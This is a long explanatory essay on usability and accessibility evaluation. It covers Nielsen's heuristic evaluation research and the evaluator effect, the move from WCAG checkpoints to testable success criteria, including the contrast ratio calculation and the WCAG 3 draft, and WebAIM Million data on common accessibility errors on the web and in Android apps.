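Nielsen and Landauer therefore recommended that a project estimate its own p from its first few evaluators. With two, p is 2 minus the ratio of the problems the pair finds to the problems one person finds on average. If one evaluator finds 10 problems on average and the two together find 16, then p is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, and the interface has about 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 problems, 9 of which neither has found. Estimates from two people are very unreliable, but they stabilize with about six.

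The usual advice to use three to five evaluators is based on cost. In one worked example, Nielsen and Landauer assumed fixed costs of $4,000, another $600 per evaluator, and a benefit of $15,000 for every problem found. Each extra evaluator, up to the sixteenth, was worth the added cost, but the ratio of benefits to costs was highest with between four and five evaluators. It made more sense to stop there, fix the problems found and inspect the new version, since fixes introduce new problems.

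### The list of ten

By 1994 other people had published their own heuristics, and Nielsen wanted a list based on more than a conversation. In *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* (1994), he took 249 usability problems from 11 projects and 101 principles from seven published sets, among them Apple's Macintosh guidelines and the original Danish list. He rated how well each principle explained each problem, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely). He made all 25,149 ratings himself, because a rater had to have worked on the projects to judge them.

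He then ran a factor analysis, a statistical technique that here grouped together principles that tended to explain the same problems. The hope was that a few groups would cover nearly everything, and they did not. The seven strongest accounted for only 30% of the variation in the ratings, and reaching 90% would have taken 53. Nielsen kept the seven and added two more principles that explained many problems, on simple visual design and on recovering from errors. The paper therefore ends with nine heuristics. The tenth, on help and documentation, was already in an expanded version of the older list, and CIRCA's *10 Usability Heuristics* gives the full set in the form that became standard:

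1. Visibility of system status: show people what is going on.
2. Match between system and the real world: use the users' words and not the programmers'.
3. User control and freedom: let people undo a step or leave.
4. Consistency and standards: make the same word or button mean the same thing everywhere.
5. Error prevention: design so that mistakes don't happen.
6. Recognition rather than recall: show the options, so that nobody has to remember them.
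7. Flexibility and efficiency of use: give experienced users shortcuts.
8. Aesthetic and minimalist design: leave out what people don't need.
9. Helping users recognize, diagnose and recover from errors: say what went wrong and how to fix it.
10. Help and documentation: make instructions easy to search.

Nielsen had no data on how the new list itself compared with the one from 1989. The best combination of ten principles he could pick from the whole pool explained at least a major part of 85% of the problems, slightly more than the 82% for the expanded 1989 list. He noted that the older list had an advantage, since many of the problems came from interfaces he had used to study it. He wrote that the new list's value for finding new problems remained to be seen. In 2024 he was more confident, describing ten factors that explained most of the problems, though he conceded that the number ten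 was somewhat arbitrary. He has left the list unchanged for 30 years, arguing that it describes miscommunication between people and machines and so does not depend on any one kind of screen.

### Four methods on one product

Researchers at Hewlett-Packard compared heuristic evaluation with other methods on HP-VUE, a graphical interface to the Unix operating system, before its release. *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) reports that four groups found 206 distinct problems. One group used a cognitive walkthrough, in which evaluators go through a task step by step and ask whether a user would know what to do next.

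| Method | Who applied it | Problems found | In the most severe third | In the least severe third | Hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic evaluation | Four interface specialists | 105 | 28 | 52 | 35 |
| User testing | One usability professional, with six users | 31 | 18 | 2 | 199 |
| Checking against 62 guidelines | Three software engineers | 35 | 12 | 11 | 86 |
| Cognitive walkthrough | Three software engineers | 35 | 9 | 10 | 43 |

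Heuristic evaluation found the most problems for the fewest hours, but the comparison mixes the method with the skill of whoever used it. The specialists who did the heuristic evaluation worked from experience and not from Nielsen's list, while the people applying the guidelines were engineers. Only 13 of the problems that the guidelines group reported came from applying a guideline. The engineers noticed the others in passing or knew them already, since two of the three had used HP-VUE before. So the study is better evidence for hiring specialists than for using any written heuristics or guidelines.

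In the user test, one participant accidentally deleted their home directory and could not log in afterwards. Nobody else found this fault, and Jeffries and colleagues could hardly imagine a general guideline that would have led an evaluator to it.

Summing up this study and two others, Lauesen (1997), in *Usability Engineering in Industrial Practice*, estimated that heuristic evaluation finds about half of the problems that users run into, and that about half of the problems it reports are false, meaning that real users never notice them. Nielsen had already objected to calling such problems false. An inconsistent screen layout may delay a user by less than a second, too little for a tester to see, but the delays add up for telephone operators who use the screen all day. He has a point about heavily used systems. Lauesen's worry is more serious on an ordinary website, because developers who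 fix faults that bother nobody have less time for the others.

### When evaluators disagree

Nielsen's use of groups depends on evaluators finding different problems, and later researchers found that evaluators differ a great deal, even in user testing. In Jacobsen, Hertzum and John's *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators analysed the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 problems they detected, 20% were found by all four and 46% were each found by only one evaluator. Hertzum and Jacobsen's *The evaluator effect* then reviewed eleven studies of heuristic evaluation, cognitive walkthroughs and thinking-aloud tests. It found that both novices and experienced evaluators differed in this way, on severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

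Rolf Molich, Nielsen's co-author in 1990, tested working professionals in a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations. In the fourth, 17 experienced teams evaluated the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York, nine of them by testing with users and eight by expert review. They reported 340 different issues. Only nine appeared in more than half of the teams' reports, and 205 appeared in just one. Of those 205, 61 were serious or critical. In the ninth evaluation, Molich gave 35 professionals the same five videos of people using a car rental site. They found over 200 problems, agreed on few of them, and often rated the severity of the same problem very differently.

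Some of the variation between evaluators may come from how their reports were merged, since two reports can describe the same fault in different words. Even so, the list a company gets from a single evaluation depends heavily on whom it hired. Heuristics therefore cannot work as a standard. No evaluator can certify that a product meets "match between system and the real world" when the next evaluator would probably return a different list.

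The defence of cheap methods is that expensive ones have the same problem. The four evaluators whom Jacobsen and colleagues studied disagreed even though they were analysing recordings of user tests. Nielsen and Molich had also said from the start that nobody should rely on a single evaluator or on heuristic evaluation alone. A team that only wants faults to fix can use an incomplete list. The defence fails when somebody wants to know whether a product is good enough, or better than a competitor's.

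### What companies did with the method

Heuristic evaluation spread quickly among usability specialists. At a 1994 conference, Microsoft's usability manager named it as one of four major recent changes in the company's approach to usability, and Microsoft later used a version of it to test its guidelines for AI products. *Heuristic Evaluation Quality Score (HEQS)* reports that, in a 2005 survey by the Usability Professionals' Association, 76% of the usability community used the method. The survey covered people whose job is usability, so it is weak evidence about ordinary developers.

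*Getting Usability Used* reports on a questionnaire that Nielsen sent to people who had attended his 1993 course on inspection methods, 42 of whom replied. Half had carried out a heuristic evaluation in the seven or eight months since the course. Of those who had ever used the method, only 24% followed the procedure he had taught. The recommended number of evaluators was three to five, but only 35% used that many, while 38% used two and 15% used one. By the formula, with p at 0.31, two evaluators find about 52% of the problems and one finds 31%. Nielsen considered it a strength of the method that it still finds some problems when people cut corners.

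Timing mattered more than interest in the subject. People who took the course because a current project needed it had since used three inspection methods on average, compared with 1.2 for those who expected no immediate need. Nielsen also found that people used heuristic evaluation somewhat more often than their ratings of its usefulness would predict, which he attributed to publicity from talks, books and satellite television programmes. Companies in general probably used the method less, because Nielsen was its main advocate and his respondents had paid to hear him teach it.

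None of this shows whether products got better. Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, examined the best-known comparisons of evaluation methods, including Nielsen's 1992 study. Uldall-Espersen (2008), in *On the understanding of industrial usability work in IT-systems development*, points out that none of the studies Gray and Salzman listed accounts for an improvement in the finished product. Researchers counted the problems evaluators found but seldom checked which ones developers had fixed.

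Lauesen, who had inside knowledge of many Danish projects, explained why the problems an evaluation lists often go unfixed. The length of the list surprises the team, which had expected the evaluation to confirm that the design was good. By then there is little time left, and developers and customers can't agree on what to fix first. When developers do try to fix a problem, they often fail because they know in detail how the machine works but not how users think. They also distrust reports of problems they have not seen, so Lauesen wanted them to attend user tests. Heuristic evaluation is weaker on this point because developers have no struggling user to watch. It also doesn't always suggest a remedy, as Nielsen and Molich conceded.

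Who reports the problem also matters. Uldall-Espersen cites a 2007 study by Asbjørn Følstad in which developers were much more likely to address issues raised by experts in the users' line of work than those raised by usability experts.

Uldall-Espersen's own case shows that a high rate of repair is possible. The system handled a special type of loan at a Danish bank and had ten users. A questionnaire, three thinking-aloud sessions and four inspections based on a different set of principles from Nielsen's found 99 distinct problems. These led to 40 redesign proposals, 30 of which were implemented. But Uldall-Espersen had built and maintained the system, was responsible for its usability and carried out some of the evaluations himself. Hardly any of Lauesen's obstacles can arise when the evaluator is also the developer, whereas most outside consultants have no control over whether the problems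 they report get fixed.

### Language models as evaluators

Language models can now carry out heuristic evaluations. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025) automated this method partly because researchers can adapt the ten heuristics to new kinds of interface. Platt (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the heuristics to 30 open-source websites, three times each. The model was fairly consistent about whether a site had a problem but less consistent about how severe the problem was, and Platt concluded that people still had to supervise it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its trouble with severity is weak evidence of what current models can do.

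This makes evaluators almost free, which removes the cost argument for stopping at five. But fifty runs of one model may not find as many problems as fifty people would. The formula assumes that evaluators miss problems independently of each other, and groups of people do well because their members miss different problems. If a model misses the same fault on every run, more runs won't find it. The consistency that Platt measured is useful in a single evaluator, but it means that repeated runs add less. Different models, or a model and a few people, would probably make a better group.

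*UXBench* (2026) tests whether usability reports help to fix interfaces, which is a separate difficulty from finding the problems. Each AI model explores the same interfaces under the same procedure and writes a report on their usability. An AI agent then tries to repair the interface from that report, and the benchmark ranks the models by how much the interface measurably improves. A correct complaint therefore earns no credit if it is too vague to guide a repair. The agent does attempt the repairs, however, whereas many of the development teams Lauesen knew did not.

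## How WCAG turned accessibility into testable rules

Two experts who apply Nielsen's heuristics to the same website will usually list different faults. A government that wants its websites to work for blind people needs testers who agree, and W3C has spent more than 25 years trying to write rules that produce that agreement.

### From checkpoints to success criteria

W3C released WCAG 1.0 in May 1999, promising "clear expectations for Web sites" (W3C, 1999). Its 14 guidelines contained 65 checkpoints. Developers must satisfy Priority 1 checkpoints, should satisfy Priority 2, and may address Priority 3. A site that met every Priority 1 checkpoint conformed at level A, one that also met Priority 2 reached AA, and one that met all 65 reached AAA.

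Many checkpoints were plain instructions, such as giving every frame a title, but others gave testers no clear way to decide whether a page passed. W3C's *List of Checkpoints for Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (1999) asks for "sufficient contrast" for viewers with a colour deficit or a black-and-white screen, but gives no number. This checkpoint was only Priority 3 for text, so a site full of pale grey text could still claim level AA. A Priority 1 checkpoint required the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content, which almost any author could claim to have used.

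The text also became harder to apply as browsers changed. Twelve checkpoints began with "Until user agents", meaning until browsers and assistive technology gained a feature they lacked in 1999, such as letting people stop text from blinking. To know whether such a checkpoint still applied, a developer had to know what users' browsers could do.

*Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) reviews the early research on WCAG 1.0. In one study, 12 experienced web developers who were new to accessibility struggled to navigate the documents and understand the wording. In another, 30% of the websites that claimed some level of conformance had overstated it.

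WCAG 2.0 followed in December 2008, with 61 success criteria in place of the checkpoints. W3C wanted each one to be testable, which meant that either software could decide it or at least 80% of knowledgeable human evaluators would agree on the answer. It also moved all advice about particular technologies into separate documents, which it can update without reopening the standard. The result has four layers:

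| Layer | For the grey hint | For an image |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Perceivable | Perceivable |
| Guideline | 1.4: make content easier to see and hear | 1.1: provide text alternatives |
| Success criterion | 1.4.3, level AA: contrast of at least 4.5:1 | 1.1.1, level A: a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose |
| Technique | Calculate the ratio and compare it with 4.5 | Put the text in the image's "alt" attribute in the page's code |

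The other three principles are that content should be operable, understandable and robust. Only the success criteria count towards conformance. Developers may meet a criterion without using W3C's techniques, though most probably use a technique W3C has already accepted. W3C also publishes common failures. One failure of the contrast criterion is setting a text colour without a background colour, because a user whose browser has a dark default background may then see dark text on a dark background.

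Later versions kept this structure. WCAG 2.1 (2018) added 17 criteria, mainly for mobile devices, low vision and cognitive disabilities, and WCAG 2.2 (2023) added nine and dropped one, for a total of 86. The contrast threshold has stayed the same since 2008, so a company that changed its greys to meet it then has not had to change them again. According to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025), ISO adopted version 2.2 in October 2025, which lets more countries adopt it formally, and the ISO edition is free.

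### Who writes the criteria

A W3C committee, now called the Accessibility Guidelines Working Group, writes WCAG. The editors of its current draft come from organisations such as the Library of Congress, Intel and the accessibility company UsableNet. The group publishes drafts, collects public comments and revises the text until it reaches consensus. W3C's members review the text before it becomes a Recommendation, W3C's name for a finished standard.

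The group also has to interpret its own text, even when a rule sets a number. In 2016 David MacDonald, one of its veteran members, asked it to settle whether a contrast of 4.48 could round up to 4.5. In the e-mail discussion, Gregg Vanderheiden, an editor of WCAG 1.0, wrote that a ban on rounding seemed to give more consistent results. The group agreed on the ban on 27 October, almost eight years after it had published the number.

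W3C's *DRAFT Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* puts conformance evaluations of websites outside the group's scope, which leaves them to site owners, paid auditors and, where a law adopts WCAG, regulators and courts.

### Calculating a contrast ratio

Criterion 1.4.3 shows what testable means at its best. W3C defines contrast through relative luminance, L, which is the brightness of a colour on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The calculation has four steps:

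1. Take the red, green and blue values of the colour, which run from 0 to 255, and divide each by 255.
2. Convert each result into an amount of light, because a screen's light does not rise in proportion to these values. If the result is 0.04045 or less, divide it by 12.92. Otherwise add 0.055, divide by 1.055 and raise the answer to the power 2.4.
3. Add the three amounts with different weights: L = 0.2126 × R + 0.7152 × G + 0.0722 × B.
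4. Do the same for the other colour, then calculate (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 belongs to the lighter colour.

A grey has three equal values, and the weights add up to 1, so step 3 changes nothing. Few people could tell the two neighbouring greys below apart. White has a luminance of 1, so the top of the fraction is 1.05.

| | #767676 on white | #777777 on white |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue value | 118 | 119 |
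| Divided by 255 | 0.4627 | 0.4667 |
| Relative luminance | 0.1812 | 0.1845 |
| Contrast ratio | 1.05 / 0.2312 = 4.54 | 1.05 / 0.2345 = 4.48 |
| Criterion 1.4.3 | Passes | Fails |

The 0.05 stands for stray light falling on the screen. It also sets the maximum ratio, since black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21. The weights in step 3 reflect how much brighter green looks than blue. Pure blue text on white has a ratio of about 8.6, while pure red is just under 4 and fails.

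Existing display standards recommended a contrast ratio of at least 3:1 for people with normal sight, and people with 20/40 vision had lost contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5. WCAG's threshold of 4.5:1 is the product of the two. The working group chose to design for 20/40 vision, and a different choice would have given a different threshold, but testers don't have to make that judgement themselves.

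A grey that passes on white can fail on another background, so the contrast has to be calculated for each pair of colours. On a very pale grey page (#F5F5F5), #767676 has a ratio of only about 4.17, so a designer who tints the background can make every hint on the site fail without changing the text. A tool that reads both colours from the page's code will catch this immediately.

### Judging a text alternative

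People who cannot see an image rely on its text alternative, which a screen reader speaks aloud. Criterion 1.1.1 requires that text to serve the same purpose as the image. If a search button shows only a magnifying glass, the alternative "Search" tells a blind user what the button does, while "magnifying glass" accurately describes the icon but not its purpose. Most testers would agree about that, but they would agree less about a news photograph of a mayor giving a speech, where the purpose might be to show who the mayor is, where the speech took place or how angry the crowd looked.

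Software can detect that an image has no text alternative and flag suspicious alternatives, such as a file name, but it cannot determine what the author wanted the image to do. AI models can now describe pictures well, and a good description is better than none, but an image's purpose often depends on the surrounding text and sometimes on intentions the page doesn't state.

This makes it hard to say what share of WCAG software can check. Criterion 1.1.1 is partly checkable, so some counts may include it and others may not. A tool that covers few of the criteria could also find most of the faults on a site, if the same few faults keep recurring. Power and colleagues wrote in 2012 that automated tests cover "only a small proportion" of WCAG 2.0, without giving a percentage. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Timeline*, the working group decided in May 2026 against making the automatically testable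 rules a conformance level of their own. It planned instead to invite toolmakers to report what their tools can test, because the answer "will change continually".

Site owners often fail to see this limit. Power and colleagues cite interviews in which 14 accessibility evaluators were themselves very unclear about which tests a tool could do and which needed a person. They also suggest that the owners who overstated their conformance may have relied too heavily on automated results. A clean report means only that the tool found no problems, but an owner can easily take it to mean that the site conforms.

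### How often testers agree

*Testability and validity of WCAG 2.0* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2010) tested W3C's 80% target by having 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluate four fairly complex web pages. About half of the success criteria missed the target. Of the problems the experts reported, 20% were false, and they overlooked 32% of the real ones. Of the problems the non-experts reported, 42% were false, and they overlooked 49% of the real ones.

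A fuller study, *Is accessibility conformance an elusive property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012), had more discouraging results. When 25 experienced evaluators audited four pages, they almost never reached 80% agreement. They averaged 70–75%, which is less impressive than it sounds because at least half the evaluators must agree on any question with two possible answers. Novices with some training agreed with each other about as often as the experienced evaluators did but were wrong more often, so agreement alone is a poor sign that an audit is correct.

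In a blog post about the study, Brajnik and colleagues wrote that the result "isn't the deal breaker it may seem", since evaluators still agreed about 70% of the time. They suggested that a discussion after the evaluation might raise agreement.

The three researchers later tried this with Markel Vigo, and the gain was small. In *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations* (Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues, 2016), 20 novices each assessed a page alone, then met in random pairs and agreed on a joint assessment. The pairs found 8% more of the real problems than individuals did, but they still missed 35%. In the 2012 study, combining the lists of two novices who never met had left only 22% missed. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people talk each other out of correct findings. Nielsen and Molich had kept their evaluators apart during the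 inspection for a similar reason.

In the 2012 study, experienced evaluators also did best when two independent audits were combined, but the combination found at most 76% of the real problems, and 24% of the problems it reported were false. Most organisations pay for one audit. These studies covered only a few pages and mostly concerned criteria that need judgement, so they are weak evidence against rules like the contrast ratio. They do give strong reason not to treat a single auditor's verdict on a whole site as fact.

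### What the criteria miss

Even if testers agreed perfectly, the criteria might not describe the problems disabled people encounter. Power and colleagues asked 32 blind screen reader users to do ordinary tasks on 16 websites, such as booking concert tickets or finding out about council tax. Ten people tried each site, thinking aloud and rating the severity of every problem they encountered. The researchers then looked for a success criterion that clearly addressed each problem.

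The participants ran into problems 1,383 times. WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4% of these instances and WCAG 1.0 covered 43.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among earlier studies of version 1.0, a British investigation with disabled users on 100 websites found that the checkpoints covered 55% of their problems, and a study of seven users on two sites found 27%.

The largest gaps concerned where information was:

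| Problem | Times it occurred | Covered by WCAG 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Information turned up on a page where users did not expect it | 99 | 0% |
| Information was missing from the page where users expected it | 88 | 0% |
| Irrelevant content came before what users needed | 86 | 45% |
| Pages loaded too slowly | 27 | 0% |
| A document had no alternative format | 17 | 0% |
| Links were broken | 10 | 0% |

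A testable rule for the first two rows would be hard to write, because those problems depend on what users expect. But software can time a page and find a broken link, so the demand for testability does not explain every omission. Power and colleagues disagreed with the view that these are usability problems that belong in a different document. WCAG already has criteria on feedback and error messages, and earlier research had found that when blind and sighted people met the same problem, the blind participants rated it as more severe.

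Meeting a criterion did not always solve the problem it addressed, either. In 8.4% of cases, the page had implemented the relevant criterion but the user still got stuck. Users reported 117 times that it was unclear where a link led, and 41 of those links passed the criterion on link purpose. Sixteen complaints were about videos that had a written description, which was enough for level A, but the users wanted a spoken one.

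Power and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that did not. But despite a wide search, they found only four sites that fully conformed. By their counts, those four averaged about 63 problems each and the other twelve about 94. With so few sites, and different tasks on each, a real benefit of that size could easily fail to reach significance. When they left out Ticketmaster, an extreme case, they did find that sites violating more criteria caused more problems per user. The study is much better evidence that conformance is not enough than that it doesn't help. Its findings also don't cover deaf people, people who cannot use a mouse or people with cognitive disabilities.

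### Testable rules and user testing

The main argument for testable criteria is that other institutions can use them. A buyer can put a criterion in a contract, a court can check whether a site met it, and a developer who objects to pale grey text can show the marketing department its contrast ratio. W3C's *Requirements for WCAG 3.0* (2026) calls for rules with only one possible meaning and wording that is easy to adopt into law, because adoption has had a "major impact on practice". A rule that required only "sufficient contrast" would not work for these purposes, because each side in a dispute could bring an expert to support its own interpretation.

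The same document acknowledges that the needs of people with low vision or cognitive disabilities tend not to fit WCAG 2's true-or-false criteria. Someone who needs plain language or a simple sequence of steps gets less from the standard than someone who needs captions, largely because captions are easier to check for.

Critics also argue that testable rules crowd out work with disabled people. *Accessibility in Practice*, from the consultancy TPGi, argues that a focus on conformance leaves little room for the context in which people use a product and doesn't directly require a team to consider disabled users' experience. A team with a fixed budget may well spend it on an audit, which produces a list of failures and a claim it can publish. Showing that this happens would require a comparison with similar companies that had no standard to meet, and neither TPGi nor Power and colleagues offers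 one. The 1989 survey of Danish software companies found that user testing was already rare a decade before WCAG existed, so the companies that now buy audits might otherwise have done nothing.

### The WCAG 3 draft

W3C has been working on a successor to WCAG 2 since the mid-2010s, partly to address needs that true-or-false criteria miss. The draft that W3C (2026) published on 10 September replaces levels A, AA and AAA with a single level of conformance, for which a product must meet every "core" requirement. W3C also proposes six tiers for reporting progress. The first covers failures that could cause physical harm or unreasonable financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk, and the second adds barriers that can stop a disabled person from proceeding. The third is conformance itself, and Bronze, Silver and Gold are above it. A company that falls short of conformance could therefore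 report that it has fixed the most dangerous failures, whereas under WCAG 2 it could report only that it had failed.

The draft also breaks some vague demands into smaller ones. WCAG 1.0 required the clearest and simplest language. The draft has separate requirements to explain abbreviations, summarize texts of 300 words or more, avoid nested clauses, and avoid unnecessary words. Testers can check the first two fairly easily. The last two are optional for conformance. The group is still asking for research on whether the 300-word threshold suits every language.

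The draft introduces "assertions" for work that no tester can verify from the outside. An organisation can state, for example, that it has tested its captions with people who need them and fixed the problems it found. It must publish who is making the statement and when the testing took place. The draft only recommends recording how many people took part, and W3C does not plan to require supporting documents. Assertions count only towards the tiers above conformance, and the group has not decided whether it could ever require them.

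This partly answers the complaint about user testing, because a company gets credit for doing it. But it also brings back the danger that Edelman described in employment law. A company could test one video with two people, publish a truthful assertion and earn the same credit as a company that tests every month. The working group has also partly taken the alternative, which is to leave user testing out of the standard's formal requirements. In May 2026 it decided to describe usability testing in the supporting documents, which do not affect conformance.

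The contrast rule is unfinished too. Version 2 sets a minimum ratio of 4.5:1, but the September draft has a placeholder because the group has not chosen a new formula. The group expects the formula to account for the size and weight of letters, which should deal better with thin fonts that pass today but are hard to read, though it may also be harder to explain to non-specialists.

W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* expects the standard to take a few more years and says WCAG 2 will stay in force for several years after that. AbilityNet's *WCAG 3.0 overview and update 2026* (2026) puts completion no earlier than 2028, and HTML5 Accessibility (2026) reports doubts within the working group that the text can reach even W3C's Candidate Recommendation stage, which comes before the final standard, within four years. In the meantime, W3C advises organisations to prepare by meeting WCAG 2.2's criteria.

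## What WCAG changed on ordinary web pages and apps

WebAIM, an organisation that offers accessibility training and testing, has scanned the home pages of a million popular websites every year since 2019. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) found text below WCAG's contrast thresholds on 83.9% of the home pages.

### A yearly scan of a million home pages

WebAIM starts from a ranking of popular domains and leaves out sites whose home page returns an error or has fewer than ten elements (units of a page's code, such as headings, images or buttons). It loads each remaining page, lets the scripts and styles run, and checks the result with its own engine, WAVE. WAVE counts a fault as an error only if it noticeably affects users and very probably fails WCAG at level A or AA.

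This approach raises few false alarms but misses many failures. WebAIM (2019) estimated that software could detect only about 25% of possible failures, and that perhaps fewer than 1% of the pages fully met level AA. The scan also covers only home pages, so it excludes pages such as a shop's checkout, where a fault can stop a purchase. WebAIM chose home pages because they get the most visits and attention from developers, and because research had found that their faults correlate with those elsewhere on a site.

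Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, gives the share of home pages with at least one detected failure for all eight years:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

Errors per page fell from 59.6 in 2019 to 51 in 2025, then rose to 56.1 in 2026. Ott suggests that a statistician would treat the latest rise in failing pages as normal variation. The rise was 1.1 percentage points, or 11,000 home pages, which is too many to be chance alone, but a change in method could explain it. WebAIM (2024) switched to a different ranking of sites and used a version of WAVE with more comprehensive tests, and errors per page jumped from 50.0 to 56.8 in that one year. We can therefore learn little from small changes between years, but it is hard to call it a success when the share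 of failing pages fell by less than two percentage points in seven years.

The share of failing pages is also a blunt measure, because a page with one faint caption counts the same as a page with two hundred. WebAIM (2025) found that 23.4% of pages had five errors or fewer. Over several years, pages with few errors had improved while pages with many had become worse, which the average does not show.

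### The same six faults every year

Six kinds of error make up 96% of everything WAVE detects. The 2026 shares below come from Wissiak, in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report*.

| Error | What goes wrong | Pages in 2019 | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast text | People with low vision cannot read it | 85.3% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| No text alternative for an image | A screen reader has nothing useful to announce | 68% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
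| No label on a form field | A blind user cannot tell what to type | 52.8% | 48.2% | 51% |
| Empty link | The link has no text that says where it leads | 58.1% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Empty button | The button has no text that says what it does | 25% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| No language set for the page | A screen reader may use the wrong pronunciation | 33.1% | 15.8% | 13.5% |

Low contrast appears on more pages than any other error and accounts for most of the detected errors, with about 34 instances on an average home page in 2026. This is partly because software detects low contrast well, so it makes up a larger share of detected errors than of all errors. Still, developers most often break the criterion that W3C made most precise, and precision does not help if nobody runs the test.

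Missing page language is the only error that has fallen steadily and by a lot. It is also the easiest to fix, because a developer sets the language once in a template that every page on the site can share. Contrast is harder to keep fixed, because a marketing department can spoil it on any page by adding a new banner.

### Bigger pages

The average home page almost doubled in size, from 782 elements in 2019 to 1,437 in 2026. WAVE flags a page if a single element is at fault, so a page with more elements has more chances of being flagged. Lancaster and Cutmore describe the latest growth as 22.5% in one year, but that is the growth since 2024. The rise from 2025 was 14%.

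A comparison of 2019 with 2025 shows what this growth hides:

| On an average home page | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 36.7 | 58.6 |
| Share of images with no text alternative | 33.6% | 18.5% |
| Images with no text alternative | 12.3 | 11 |
| Form fields | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Share of form fields with no label | 59% | 34.2% |
| Form fields with no label | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Developers left out an image's text alternative almost half as often in 2025 as in 2019, but blind visitors still met nearly as many images without one. The improvement in form fields may come partly from a change in measurement, because in 2025 WebAIM also accepted a field's "title" attribute as a label. No similar change explains the improvement in images. That improvement is among the better evidence that everyday practice has changed, although there is no comparable web without WCAG to show how much of the change the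 guidelines caused.

WebAIM itself distrusts error rates that count every element on a page. The share of elements with an error fell from about 7.6% in 2019 to 4.1% in 2025, but modern pages contain large numbers of invisible containers that developers use for layout, and these lower the rate without removing any errors. The rates for images and form fields don't have this problem because they don't count layout containers.

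Much of a page's code comes from outside the company that owns the site. In 2025, pages that used the advertising network Criteo averaged 80.7 accessibility errors, and pages that used most other ad networks also exceeded the overall average of 51. Even if a site owner requires its own developers to write accessible code, an ad network can still place an advert with low-contrast text on the page.

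### Pages that use ARIA

ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications) is extra markup, defined by W3C, that describes parts of a page to assistive technology. If a developer makes a button out of a plain box, a screen reader will not recognise it as a button until the developer adds an attribute that gives the box that role. The attribute changes only what the screen reader announces, so the developer still has to write code that makes the box respond to the keyboard.

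In 2025, the 79.4% of home pages that used ARIA averaged 57 errors, and the rest averaged 27. WebAIM pointed out that this does not prove ARIA creates the errors, because the pages that use it are also more complex. Size alone could produce this gap if, for example, 4.1% of elements were faulty on both kinds of page, and pages with ARIA averaged about 1,390 elements and the others about 660. Comparing pages of equal size would test this, but WebAIM did not do so.

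The mix of errors is another reason to doubt that ARIA causes the extra errors. Low contrast made up about 58% of detected errors that year, and ARIA attributes can hardly cause it because they don't set colours. Pages with ARIA also had about 23 more errors than the others in WebAIM's 2022 report, 15 more in 2024 and 30 more in 2025. Developers' skill at using ARIA probably did not change that much between reports.

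ARIA does cause some errors, however. WebAIM found that 35% of ARIA menus introduced barriers in 2025 because they lacked other markup they needed. Only 4.5% of pages had an ARIA menu, too few to explain 30 extra errors on the average page. But a broken menu can be worse than none, because a screen reader may announce a menu that then doesn't respond to the usual keys.

### What ready-made parts pass on

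Gould's contemporaries at Apple and IBM put their rules into toolkits, and web developers today also build pages from parts that others wrote. WebAIM records which technologies each page uses, so its data offer a rough test of whether reused parts spread good or bad practice.

Site builders should show the effect most clearly, because a customer adopts a whole template. In 2019, pages built with Squarespace averaged 32.7 errors and those on the blogging service Blogger 192.0. In 2025, the averages ranged from 27.6 for the design tool Divi to 97.0 for the Russian system 1C-Bitrix. These differences probably come partly from the templates, but they also reflect the customers. Russian-language pages averaged 84.6 errors across all technologies, so 1C-Bitrix pages are not much worse than that average.

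The effect of frameworks, the code libraries on which developers build interactive pages, is harder to judge. Pages that used React averaged 65.5 errors in 2019, about 10% more than pages without it. By 2025 they averaged 42.4, about 17% below the overall figure. Wissiak plausibly credits better documentation and tools that catch mistakes before release. But the number of React pages in the sample more than doubled in that time, so the 2025 pages are largely from different sites, perhaps with better-funded teams.

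AngularJS, an older framework, suggests that these rankings are weak evidence about the frameworks themselves. Pages that used it had 7% more errors than average in 2024, 26% fewer in 2025 and 36% more in 2026. Google had stopped supporting AngularJS by early 2022, so the framework itself is unlikely to have improved and then got worse. Either the set of sites changed or WebAIM's software identified the framework differently. Wissiak was similarly puzzled by SweetAlert2, a library for pop-up messages that its makers describe as accessible. Pages that used it had 81% more errors than average, although a pop-up library doesn't determine the colours of the page behind it.

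Studies of Android apps look at one fault, image buttons without labels. An image button shows a picture, such as a dustbin for "delete", and a screen reader can announce it only if the developer has written a label for it. Ross and colleagues studied missing labels much as epidemiologists study a disease across a population, and found them widespread, according to *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026). Fok and colleagues then followed the fault through successive versions of apps. *Accessible or Not?* (2022) points out that earlier researchers had checked only a few hundred apps. One large study had explored its apps with a Google tool that taps at random and so can miss many screens.

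*Unblind Your Apps* (2020) reports that more than 77% of 10,408 apps from Google's app store had at least one image-based button without a label. Among photography apps, 71.8% left more than four fifths of these buttons unlabelled, while about 40% of apps in categories such as finance and business left fewer than a fifth unlabelled. Popular apps were not noticeably better than less popular ones.

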